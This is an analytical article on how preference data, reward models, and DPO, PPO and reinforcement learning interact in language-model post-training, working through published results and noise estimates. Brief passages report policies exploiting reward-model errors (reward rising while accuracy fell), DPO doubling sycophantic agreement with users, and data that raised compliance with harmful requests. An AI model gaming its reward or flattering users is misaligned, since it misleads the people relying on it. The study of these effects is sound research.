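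Refitting the reward model didn't reliably fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The larger reward model helped most when the researchers combined the reward models from all rounds, by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. Size and ensembling therefore look like complements here, as in some of Coste and colleagues' tests.

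### When to pay for accuracy

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. A developer who uses best-of-n can therefore reasonably spend on accuracy alone, provided accuracy is tested on prompts and answers like those the system will face. With PPO and similar methods, the same money may achieve little if the reward model gives the policy's own answers nearly equal scores.

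The developer can check this cheaply before paying for more labels by sampling several answers to each training prompt from the current policy, looking at the spread of the reward model's scores, and asking careful raters to rank some of the answers. If the scores are well spread but in the wrong order, a more accurate reward model should help. If the order is right but the scores are bunched together, better ranking can't fix the problem.

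The source of the comparisons may matter more than their number. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, when half of the comparisons came from the policy instead of none, reward variance rose from 0.314 to 0.555 and accuracy on the policy's answers rose from 58.7% to 64.0%. Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers fell by 0.4 percentage points, so the two reward models would have looked almost the same on a standard benchmark.

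The less accurate proxies beat the gold reward only early in training, so a developer should care more about reward variance when planning a short run and more about accuracy when planning a long one.

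## What does an experiment that varied several layers at once show?

The experiments described so far changed one or two layers at a time and used different models, data and measures, so their results don't combine into a single account of the pipeline. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed four parts of one pipeline: the preference data, the training algorithm, the reward model, and the prompts that the policy answers during training.

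The researchers started with TÜLU 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 2. They trained it with DPO on 14 preference datasets and compared DPO with PPO on five of them. For PPO, they then varied the reward model's size (13 or 70 billion parameters), its training data (two sets) and the prompts. They tested each model on 11 benchmarks in six groups: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The overall average weights each group equally.

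This 2024 result comes from a model whose base dates from 2023. Current models start with much higher scores on most of these benchmarks, so the effect sizes may not carry over to them.

Ivison and colleagues mostly improved one part at a time and kept each improvement, rather than testing every combination of the four parts. Some of their tables still contain the four results needed to calculate an interaction between two parts. They report no interactions, so every interaction given below for their study is calculated from their published figures.

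### One improvement at a time

Ivison and colleagues rank better preference data first, then the choice of algorithm, a better reward model, and additional training prompts. Their averages show the first three steps.

| Training | Overall average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.8 | |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 57.8 | +1.0 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +3.2 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback, 13B reward model | 62.2 | +1.2 |
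| PPO on UltraFeedback, 70B reward model | 62.8 | +0.6 |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of people's choices between two answers. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored answers from many models. The team cut HH-RLHF to the size of UltraFeedback, about 61,000 comparisons, so the amount of data can't explain the gain of 3.2 points. But the datasets differ in their raters, elicitation protocol, prompts and answers, so the gain is hard to credit to any one layer.

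A cleaner test of the elicitation protocol used only UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had given each answer an overall score and separate scores for aspects such as honesty and helpfulness. Choosing the preferred answer by the average of the aspect scores, instead of by the overall score, raised the policy's average from 60.3 to 61.0 with the same rater, prompts and training algorithm.

Some preference data made the policy worse. DPO on 2024 votes from Chatbot Arena lowered the average score from 56.8 to 51.7. The safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1, while the average of the other scores rose. Instruction following improved, so the voters were probably rewarding a real quality, but they may also have preferred answers that complied with harmful requests.

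Average scores under DPO therefore varied by more than 9 points across datasets, while switching from DPO to PPO added 0.7 points on average. Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's co-authors, wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that algorithmic variants normally differ less than popular datasets do.

### Does better data make PPO more useful?

The gain attributed to each step in the table depends on the order of the steps. PPO adds 1.2 points with UltraFeedback but would have added almost nothing with HH-RLHF.

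| Overall average | DPO | PPO | Gain from PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |
| Gain from UltraFeedback | 3.2 | 4.3 | |

The interaction is 62.2 − 61.0 − 57.9 + 57.8 = +1.1, so better data and PPO look like complements. This would fit the earlier finding that a better reward model makes further optimization more valuable. PPO, unlike DPO, can exploit errors that poor data leaves in a separate reward model.

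However, most of the interaction comes from a single benchmark. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moving to UltraFeedback added 9.3 points under DPO and 13.5 under PPO. TruthfulQA makes up a sixth of the overall average, so this 4.2-point difference contributes 0.7 of the 1.1 points. In reasoning and coding, the interaction was only about 0.1 points.

The other datasets give some further evidence. PPO added 0.6 points on StackExchange, which ranks answers by users' votes, and 0.3 on Nectar, another set of GPT-4 judgments. Using these as the starting point instead of HH-RLHF gives interactions of +0.6 and +0.9. All three estimates are positive, but they aren't independent, because each uses the same two UltraFeedback runs. If the UltraFeedback PPO run scored half a point too high by chance, all three interactions would be half a point too high.

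An appendix gives some reason to suspect this, because it reports a score of 61.7 for the same setup that scores 62.2 in the main results. Using the lower figure would reduce the three interactions to +0.6, +0.1 and +0.4.

PPO's advantage over DPO also varied widely between skills. On average across the five datasets, PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. A developer who mostly wanted a truthful model might reasonably have chosen DPO for every dataset except UltraFeedback, where PPO scored higher on truthfulness.

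### Reward model size and reward model data

The team trained reward models of two sizes on each of two datasets, UltraFeedback alone and a larger mix that added other preference datasets. They tested the reward models directly, on RewardBench and by best-of-n selection, then used each one to train a policy with PPO. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge how often the policy's answer beats a reference answer.

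| | 13B, UltraFeedback | 13B, mix | 70B, UltraFeedback | 70B, mix | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 61.0 | 79.8 | 73.6 | 73.9 | −18.5 |
| Best-of-n | 56.9 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 60.6 | −1.9 |
| GSM8K after PPO | 53.0 | 51.0 | 58.0 | 51.5 | −4.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | 26.1 | 25.7 | 26.7 | 31.6 | +5.3 |
| Overall average after PPO | 62.2 | 61.6 | 62.8 | 61.8 | −0.4 |

On RewardBench, the mix alone adds 79.8 − 61.0 = 18.8 points, the larger size alone adds 73.6 − 61.0 = 12.6, and the two together add 73.9 − 61.0 = 12.9. The interaction is therefore 12.9 − 18.8 − 12.6 = −18.5 points.

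That interaction is more negative than complete overlap would produce. If size and data fixed exactly the same errors, the 70B model trained on the mix would have matched the better of the two single improvements, at 79.8, and the interaction would have been −12.6. Instead, it scored 5.9 points lower than the 13B model trained on the same mix. A larger model learning less from the same data is surprising, and a poorly tuned training run could explain it. One reward model is not enough to show that size and data are substitutes in general.

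On GSM8K, the mix lowered accuracy at both reward model sizes, so "substitutes" isn't really the right word for the negative interaction. The larger reward model raised accuracy by 5 points with UltraFeedback but by only 0.5 with the mix, which means that the wrong data removed most of the benefit of size.

On AlpacaEval 2, by contrast, the two improvements are complements. Neither did much alone, but together they raised the score by 5.5 points.

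In the earlier examples, the sign changed when one outcome was expressed on two scales, such as win rates and Elo ratings. Here it changes because the outcomes differ, so choosing a better scale can't settle which sign is right. A company building a mathematics tutor should not pay for both the mix and the larger reward model, while one building a general chat assistant might want to.

The overall average hides this disagreement. GSM8K is one of two reasoning benchmarks, so it makes up a twelfth of the average, and AlpacaEval 2 is one of three instruction-following benchmarks, so it makes up an eighteenth. They contribute about −0.4 and +0.3 points to the overall interaction. Averaging only these two benchmarks, with equal weight, would give an interaction of +0.4 instead of the −0.4 in the last row. Whether two improvements count as substitutes or complements can therefore depend on the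 choice of benchmarks and weights.

The amount of training matters too. Ivison and colleagues trained their best policy, which used the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, for three passes over the prompts instead of one. Its AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving throughout, but its GSM8K score peaked after one pass, and its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, peaked after half a pass. Comparing the layers after half a pass or three passes could therefore have shown different interactions.

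### What else changed with the reward model

The policies trained with the 70B reward models had a KL penalty coefficient of 0.0325, while the others had 0.05. The measured effect of reward model size therefore includes the effect of a penalty about a third weaker. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO's results are sensitive to the penalty, so the difference can't be ignored. The difference doesn't affect the first two rows of the table, which don't involve PPO.

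Developers have good reason to retune the penalty for each reward model, so the gain of 0.6 points is a useful measure of how much a larger reward model helps after some retuning. But it doesn't separate the effect of the larger reward model from that of the weaker penalty. Doing so would require two more runs, one with each reward model under the other's penalty.

The larger reward models also had to start from a different model than the 13-billion-parameter policy. Malik and colleagues later found that such a mismatch can cancel the benefit of a more accurate reward model under PPO. A similar effect may have hidden part of the benefit of larger reward models here, as may differences in reward variance, which Razin and colleagues linked to how fast a policy learns.

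### New prompts need a reward model that can judge them

PPO trains on the policy's own answers, so a developer can add prompts from a new domain without collecting judgments of the answers. Whether this works depends on how well the reward model scores answers in that domain.

Ivison and colleagues tested targeted prompts by training on questions from GSM8K's training set. With 70B reward models, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% to as much as 62%. The new prompts helped less with weaker reward models. Targeted prompts and a stronger reward model are therefore complements, at least in mathematics.

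This is probably the most useful interaction in the study, because the mechanism is easy to understand. UltraFeedback contains mostly general requests, so a reward model trained on it has to generalize to multi-step arithmetic. If it can't tell a correct solution from a wrong one, more arithmetic prompts only train the policy to earn higher scores from an unreliable reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a more recent post-training recipe, reports a similar problem. Prompts that its reward model couldn't score reliably led to slow reward growth, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

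The benefit was also narrow. The GSM8K prompts came from the same source as the test questions, about the closest match possible. A broader mix with extra mathematics and coding prompts had little or no effect on TÜLU 2's overall average.

For a policy built from Llama 3, training with PPO on the mixed prompts gave a much lower overall average than training on the ordinary ones (58.9 versus 65.8). That 6.9-point drop is larger than any gain in the main sequence of improvements. If the drop is real, the right prompts depend heavily on the policy's starting model. But it could equally be the result of one unstable run, and the paper's reporting of its Llama 3 results is unreliable, because DPO beat PPO there according to the text, while the table shows the reverse.

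### How much of this could be noise?

Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, because the order of the data and the sampled outputs vary. Ivison and colleagues trained each policy only once because, they say, more runs would have cost too much. Training one policy with PPO and a 13B reward model took three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips.

Single runs are a particular problem for interactions. Suppose each of the four cells has n runs, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of s. The main effect of an improvement is its average effect with and without the other improvement:

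Main effect of A = ½ [Y(AB) − Y(B) + Y(A) − Y(0)]

Each cell's average has a variance of s²/n. The main effect is ½ times the difference between the sum of two averages and the sum of the other two, so its variance is ¼ of the four variances added together, and its standard error is s/√n. The interaction combines the same four averages without the factor of ½, so its standard error is 2s/√n. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, detecting an interaction as large as a main effect takes four times as many runs, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many.

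The two UltraFeedback scores, 62.2 and 61.7, are the only direct hint of s for the overall average. They differ by 0.5, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.35. An estimate from one pair is extremely uncertain, and the true value could easily be several times larger.

If s is 0.5 and each cell has one run, an estimated interaction has a standard error of 1.0. The table compares this standard error with the study's main results.

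| Result | Estimate | Standard error if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback, with DPO | +3.2 | 0.7 |
| DPO to PPO, average over five datasets | +0.7 | 0.3 |
| Overall score to aspect scores | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 13B to 70B reward model, UltraFeedback | +0.6 | 0.7 |
| Interaction of data and algorithm | +1.1 | 1.0 |
| Interaction of reward model size and data | −0.4 | 1.0 |

The benefit of better data is clear. PPO's advantage over DPO is fairly well supported, because it rests on five comparisons. The other results, including both interactions, are within about one standard error of zero, so the interactions are consistent with complements, substitutes or neither. The order at the bottom of Ivison and colleagues' ranking is also uncertain.

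An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction whose true size is about 2.8 standard errors. With s = 0.5, that takes 7 runs per cell for an interaction of 1.1 points, and 49 per cell, or 196 in all, for one of 0.4. At three days each, 196 consecutive runs would take more than a year and a half. But a laboratory has little reason to do that many runs, since knowing the sign of such a small interaction would hardly change what it should buy.

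The interactions on individual benchmarks are larger but also noisier. All four GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests that the team tested on 200 of the benchmark's 1,319 questions. If so, the interaction of −4.5 points equals nine answers. Its standard error would be about 7 points if the four tests were independent, before allowing for any variation between training runs. The true standard error is lower because all four policies answered the same questions, but the interaction is still weak evidence. The rise from 46% to 62% with the GSM8K prompts is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

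AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so the same calculation gives the interaction of +5.3 a standard error of about 3 points, which makes it only suggestive. On RewardBench, the interaction of −18.5 is far too large to come from the choice of test questions, but it could come from one bad reward model training run. Repeating PPO with the same four reward models wouldn't reveal that. The five rows of the table share those reward models, so one bad run would distort every row.

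### Later studies

No later study seems to have crossed preference data, reward models and algorithms on this scale. Several have examined one or two of these more carefully.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared eight algorithms on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using about 240 runs. One of the algorithms was SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the policy with its starting model.

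| GSM8K accuracy | 1.5B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SimPO was 10.4 points worse than DPO with the smaller policy and 2.0 points better with the larger one, so the interaction is about +12.4 points. Because the better algorithm differs between the two policies, rescaling the scores couldn't remove the interaction. A laboratory that chooses an algorithm by testing small models may therefore choose the wrong one for its large models.

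Part of this apparent reversal may come from the test's scoring, which gives credit only for answers in the right format. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8% and plain supervised fine-tuning 76.4%. Based on Li's figures, a more lenient method of finding the answer would give about 80.9% and 80.3%, so almost all of SimPO's advantage came from better formatting. The 7B policies also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, while the smaller ones trained all their weights. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, but Li lacked the resources to test that at 7 billion.

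Li also discovered that many supposedly separate runs were identical because the code that orders the training data did not use the random seed. The variation between runs therefore appeared to be zero. After Li fixed the bug, the standard deviation between runs of the 1.5B policy ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 points, depending on the algorithm. At 3B, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

These figures come from small models and one benchmark, and an average over 11 benchmarks should vary less. But if GSM8K scores in the 2024 study varied by 2 points between runs, that variation alone would give its GSM8K interaction of −4.5 a standard error of 4.

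Even with repeated runs, a study can miss sizable effects. Li trained 20 versions of DPO five times each and found none significantly better than the original. Li claims this design could reliably detect differences of 1 point, but scores for the original DPO had a standard deviation of 2.3. With that much variation, five runs of each version can reliably detect only differences of about 4.6 points or more, and correcting for 19 comparisons raises the threshold further. The best version scored 4.1 points higher than the original. The result shows that most changes to the DPO loss have no large benefit here, but they could still have smaller ones.

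*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) studied only the data, training two base models with DPO on five public datasets under the same settings. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) studied the optimization layer, comparing 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs on 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. Neither study varied the quality of the preference data and the size of the reward model together.

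Spangher and colleagues varied two forms of restraint together, the learning rate and the weight of the KL penalty. They suggest that combining small updates with a strong penalty may constrain the policy too much, which would make the two substitutes. Their list of the best settings doesn't clearly support this. Among 45 winning combinations for 15 of the algorithms, 30 used the smallest learning rate and 14 used the strongest penalty. If the two choices were unrelated, about 9 combinations would have had both, and 9 did. The full grid of scores would be a better test, because a list of winners doesn't show how much worse the other settings were.

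Replicated factorial experiments are starting to appear for narrower questions. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) changed how much a reward model rewards particular features of an answer, such as a summary or a list of resources, and included a placebo for comparison. It also identified a complication with RLOO, which doesn't rescale the reward model's scores. A reward model whose scores for the same prompt are more spread out acts like a higher learning rate, so an experiment meant to vary only the reward model may also vary the strength of optimization. The researchers therefore repeated their factorial runs with a separate reward scale for each model.

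## What can published post-training reports tell us?

Developers' reports describe much larger training efforts than most of the experiments so far. Many include ablations, which test how much each part of a recipe contributes. But developers rarely design these tests to show how the parts combine, so what we can learn from a report depends on the kind of ablation it includes.

### Three kinds of ablation

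Suppose a recipe contains two improvements, A and B, and a benchmark average comes out as follows.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 50 | 56 |
| With A | 56 | 57 |

A build-up ablation adds improvements one after another. If the score is 50 with neither A nor B, 56 with either one alone, and 57 with both, whichever the developer adds first gets credit for 6 points and the other gets credit for 1. The order alone determines this split, because either improvement produces most of the gain by itself.

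A removal ablation starts from the finished recipe and takes out one part at a time. Here, removing either part alone lowers the score by 1 point, so both look almost useless. A developer who dropped both for that reason would lower the score by 7 points.

A joint ablation tests all four combinations of A and B. The score is 50 with neither, 56 with either one alone, and 57 with both. The interaction is 57 − 56 − 56 + 50 = −5, so A and B are substitutes.

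Removal ablations have the opposite bias when the parts are complements. If A and B each scored only 51 alone but reached 57 together, removing either would lower the score by 6 points. Those losses add up to 12 points, although the whole recipe gained only 7.

The two simpler designs can sometimes be combined to measure the interaction. Adding A to the baseline gains Y(A) − Y(0), and removing A from the finished recipe loses Y(AB) − Y(B). The interaction is the second difference minus the first. A report that builds up from the baseline to A and then to AB, and also tests the finished recipe without A, therefore contains all four cells, even if no single table shows them together. With more than two parts, the same subtraction gives the combined effect of A's interactions with all the other parts.

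### Does the gain from preference tuning survive reinforcement learning?

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of fully open models, tests two training stages jointly. After supervised fine-tuning, the team trains its reasoning models with DPO and then with reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. Programs check the answers in mathematics, coding and instruction following, and a language model scores the chat answers.

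The team tested the 7-billion-parameter model with and without each of the last two stages, using 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Average of ten benchmarks | Before RL | After RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 70.1 | 71.9 | 1.8 |
| With DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 | 1.4 |
| Gain from DPO | 2.6 | 2.2 | |

Most of the gain from DPO remained after reinforcement learning. The interaction is −0.4 (−0.3 before rounding), so the gains from the two stages are nearly additive. The final score was higher with DPO, but on this average reinforcement learning added slightly less after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. The report's introduction claims that it yields greater improvements after DPO.

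An interaction this small could easily be noise. The Olmo team measured how much scores vary by evaluating 14 models three times each, and found standard deviations from about 0.2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to 1.5 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Those figures imply a standard error of up to about 0.4 for the interaction. Including differences between training runs would make the standard error larger.

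Single benchmarks show bigger interactions, in both directions.

| | Fine-tuning only | DPO | RL | DPO and RL | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 | −4.6 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 | −3.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 | +1.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 | +4.0 |

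Reinforcement learning improved the LiveCodeBench score of the model without DPO and lowered the score of the model with DPO. The effects were reversed on BIG-Bench Hard. Rescaling the scores cannot remove these reversals, and the interactions are several times larger than evaluation noise would produce, but variation between training runs might still explain them. The released 7B model, which went through all the stages, scored 75.2 on LiveCodeBench, slightly above the DPO model.

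Scores recorded during training suggest that DPO and reinforcement learning are substitutes for skills that both stages train, while DPO's other gains mostly persist. On Omega, a set of mathematics problems, the models with and without DPO had similar scores by the end of reinforcement learning. That stage included 15,000 training prompts of the same kind, so it could teach what DPO had taught. Reinforcement learning did not improve scores on AlpacaEval, and the DPO model kept its lead there.

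The comparison is slightly flawed because the two reinforcement learning runs used different prompts. The team had removed the prompts that each run's starting model already solved easily. The model without DPO did about as well with either set, which suggests that the difference hardly mattered.

The report's other results by stage are build-ups, and they are easy to misread. These are for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

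| | Fine-tuning | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |

We can't tell whether long reinforcement learning erased everything DPO added to chat quality, as it appears to have done, because nobody ran the 2,300 steps without DPO first. If those steps alone had lowered the score from 69.1 to 60, DPO would still be contributing about 9 points at the end.

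### The best checkpoint now may not be the best later

The Olmo team found a case where the usual practice of tuning one stage, picking the best model and moving on would have been a mistake. In their preference data for the non-reasoning models, the chosen answers tended to be longer than the rejected ones, so DPO made the models wordy. The team filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs so that the two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

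The filter lowered benchmark scores after DPO, especially in mathematics, where long answers help. After reinforcement learning, however, the model that started with the filtered data did better, and its training was more stable. The filter and reinforcement learning are therefore complements. This conclusion doesn't depend on how the scores are scaled, because the filter's effect changes from negative to positive.

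The team attributes the advantage to the 8,000-token limit on the 7B model's answers during reinforcement learning. A model that uses fewer tokens per step can fit more reasoning into that limit. This is a conjecture, and a longer limit might have removed the advantage. The team also trained from two DPO candidates instead of only the one with the best average. Developers who can't test every combination can take the same precaution with little extra work.

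### When "complementary" means better together

*Olmo 3* also compares two sources of preference pairs for the non-reasoning model. In one, each pair contains an answer from a large model and an answer from a small one, and the large model's answer is assumed to be better. In the other, GPT-4.1 scores answers from several models.

| Average of nine benchmarks | Without GPT-judged pairs | With GPT-judged pairs |
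|---|---|---|
| Without large-over-small pairs | 51.9 | 57.4 |
| With large-over-small pairs | 57.6 | 60.4 |

The team correctly calls the gains complementary in the sense that both sources together beat either one alone. In the sense used here, they are substitutes, because the interaction is negative (60.4 − 57.6 − 57.4 + 51.9 = −2.7). The GPT-judged pairs add 5.5 points alone but only 2.8 on top of the other source, and 2.8 is the relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to pay for them as a second source.

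Much of that gain comes from BIG-Bench Hard, where training on the combined data gave a score of 66.9 and training on either source alone gave no more than 54. On the other eight benchmarks, adding the GPT-judged pairs raised the average by only about 1 point.

The team developed the GPT-judged pairs in steps. The older data, from the previous OLMo model, gave an average of 55.5. Replacing the judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1 and using newer models to write the answers gave 55.4. Then including answers from weak models in every set raised the average to 56.3, and always using the worst answer as the rejected one raised it to 57.4.

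In this order, the weaker rejected answers get credit for 2.0 points and the better judge gets none. But the team didn't report testing the same changes with the old judge. The better judge was unnecessary if those changes would have worked equally well without it. If the changes needed a judge that could reliably find the best and worst answers, then the changes and the judge are complements, and the judge deserves some of the credit.

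### Can contrast within a pair replace a strong rater?

The large-over-small pairs come from earlier work on delta learning. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when it could already write a better answer than either.

They first tested this with a simple feature, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, because the model imitated them. DPO on pairs where three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

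Geng and colleagues then simplified the preference data behind Tülu 3, a 2024 open model also from the Allen Institute. In the original recipe, strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts but took every chosen answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, without having a rater compare them.

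| Training data for DPO | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning) | 57.2 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |
| 3B over 1.5B, labeled by model size | 63.4 |
| 3B over 1.5B, labeled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |

On this average, a clear contrast made up for both weaker generators and the lack of a rater, which is an offset in the sense used earlier. The last two rows also show that a strong rater added nothing once the contrast was in place, but they don't show what it would have added to pairs with little contrast.

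A simple model suggests that contrast and rater accuracy should be substitutes. Suppose the quality difference between the larger and smaller models' answers is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation 1. If the larger model's answer is always chosen, the average gap between chosen and rejected answers is m. A perfect rater chooses the smaller model's answer when it is better, which raises the average gap.

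| Average gap between chosen and rejected | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled by model size | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Labeled by a perfect rater | 0.80 | 1.17 | 2.02 |
| Gain from the rater | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Raters help most when the two answers come from equally good models. In the real data, GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of pairs. If GPT-4o were always right, m would be about 0.86, and the rater would widen the average gap by about a quarter.

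Even that may not help, because widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers eventually stops improving results. Geng and colleagues trained on pairs from all 21 combinations of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. The quality of the chosen answers still mattered somewhat. When they came from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than the policy being trained, the pairs helped less than their gap predicted. Training on pairs in which the 72B model's answer was chosen over the 32B or 14B model's made the policy worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO lowered the probability of both answers, which is especially harmful when both are better than what the policy writes.

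GPT-4o's labels made more difference to some benchmark scores than to the average. On TruthfulQA, they led to a score of 62.4, compared with 57.7 for labels based on size. A developer who cares most about truthfulness might therefore still want GPT-4o as the rater.

### Why two weak models can teach a stronger one

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple method of sorting examples into two classes. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the cosine of its angle with the true direction. Call this cosine α₀ for the student, α_c for the better teacher and α_r for the worse one. Training moves the student toward the better teacher's labels and away from the worse one's. Given enough dimensions and suitable training settings, the student improves if:

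(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's errors. If the teachers have cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 and the student has a cosine of 0.8, the left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student can learn from two teachers worse than itself if the overlap is below 0.09. If the student's cosine is 0.95, the left side falls to about 0.02, and a much smaller overlap is enough to prevent improvement.

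The proof works for most pairs of teachers because random directions in a space with many dimensions barely overlap. But the errors of language models trained on similar text may overlap more than random directions do.

Errors that both teachers make equally often cancel out, because only the difference between the teachers matters. Training amplifies errors that the better teacher makes more often, as it did with the bold headings. Olmo 3's data has a length bias of this kind. In a fifth of the large-over-small pairs, the chosen answer was more than 564 tokens longer than the rejected one.

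Flattery may be another. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often models agree with users when they shouldn't. For the 7B Olmo 3 model, this rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. It was higher after training only on large-over-small pairs than after training only on GPT-judged ones. Contrast can replace a rater in raising benchmark averages, but the rater may also have filtered out some differences the model shouldn't learn.

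### Do the chosen answers matter more than the rejected ones?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put more weight on absolute quality. They trained the same Tülu 3 starting model with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, varying which of five answers to each prompt they paired. A separate reward model had ranked the answers.

When the rejected answer was always the worst one, improving the chosen answer from second-worst to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answer was always the best one, changing the rejected answer from second-best to worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. The quality of the chosen answers therefore mattered more than that of the rejected ones.

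They also crossed the quality of the chosen answers with the size of the gap.

| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-quality chosen answers | 21.3% | 24.3% |
| Higher-quality chosen answers | 28.4% | 33.0% |

The interaction is +1.6 points, but the four cells don't isolate the two factors, because the chosen answers in the large-gap sets were also better. When Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers the same and changed only the rejected ones, a wider gap added just 0.8 to 1.4 points. Most of the apparent benefit of contrast in the table probably came from better chosen answers.

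Mixing in answers written by the policy itself produced a cleaner interaction. When these answers made up 10% of the data, the win rate rose by 4.9 points if the chosen answers were good and by 1.9 points if they were poor. The interaction is +3.0 points, or about +20 in Elo, so the policy's own answers and good chosen answers are complements by this measure. On TruthfulQA the interaction was −2.0 points, because the policy's own answers lowered the score only when the chosen answers were good.

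The two studies measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with delta learning. Pan and colleagues emphasize AlpacaEval, which responds strongly to the style of an answer. In their study, accuracy on GSM8K rose by only 1.1 points between the lowest and highest quality of chosen answers. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, most of them tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding. They also always paired answers from models of two different sizes, whereas Pan and colleagues ranked answers to the same prompt, so "low quality" means something different in each study.

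The theories are closer than the conclusions. Pan and colleagues prove that the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is proportional to:

starting model × (chosen / rejected)^(1/λ)

Here "chosen" and "rejected" are the probabilities of an answer among the chosen and rejected data, and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose the yeast answer makes up 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones, the list of causes makes up the rest of both, and the starting model finds the two equally likely. The optimal policy then gives the yeast answer 69% of the time with λ = 1 and about 99.97% of the time with λ = 0.1.

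Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a model to write much better answers than the chosen ones. But they note that developers often set λ between 0.03 and 0.1, where their own formula goes far beyond the chosen data. Their claim is better supported when good answers are missing from the data. They prove that DPO then can't make those answers more likely, though the proof doesn't account for how real language models generalize. For example, the model that went from 6 headings to 81 was never trained on an answer with more than three.

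### What the reports leave out

Developers tune a recipe around the parts they keep. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation of Olmo models, found that those models needed much higher learning rates than the Llama 3.1 models used in Tülu 3. Anyone who had swapped one base model for the other without retuning would have blamed the model for poor results caused by the learning rate. Removal ablations have the same problem, because removing a part while leaving everything else tuned for it exaggerates its contribution.

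Selection also affects which interactions we see. A team that tries ten additions keeps those that improve its existing recipe and drops those that add little because they substitute for something already in it. The parts it keeps will therefore look more complementary than a random set of improvements would, even if most improvements are substitutes.

Published reports rarely give numbers for combinations that failed. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the published record as the small fraction of runs that worked. His book documents his own failures, including a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *Olmo 3* is more open about failure than most reports and includes the disappointing upgrade of the GPT judge, but it gives only a sentence each to several other ideas, such as rewards for puzzles and for controlling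 length.

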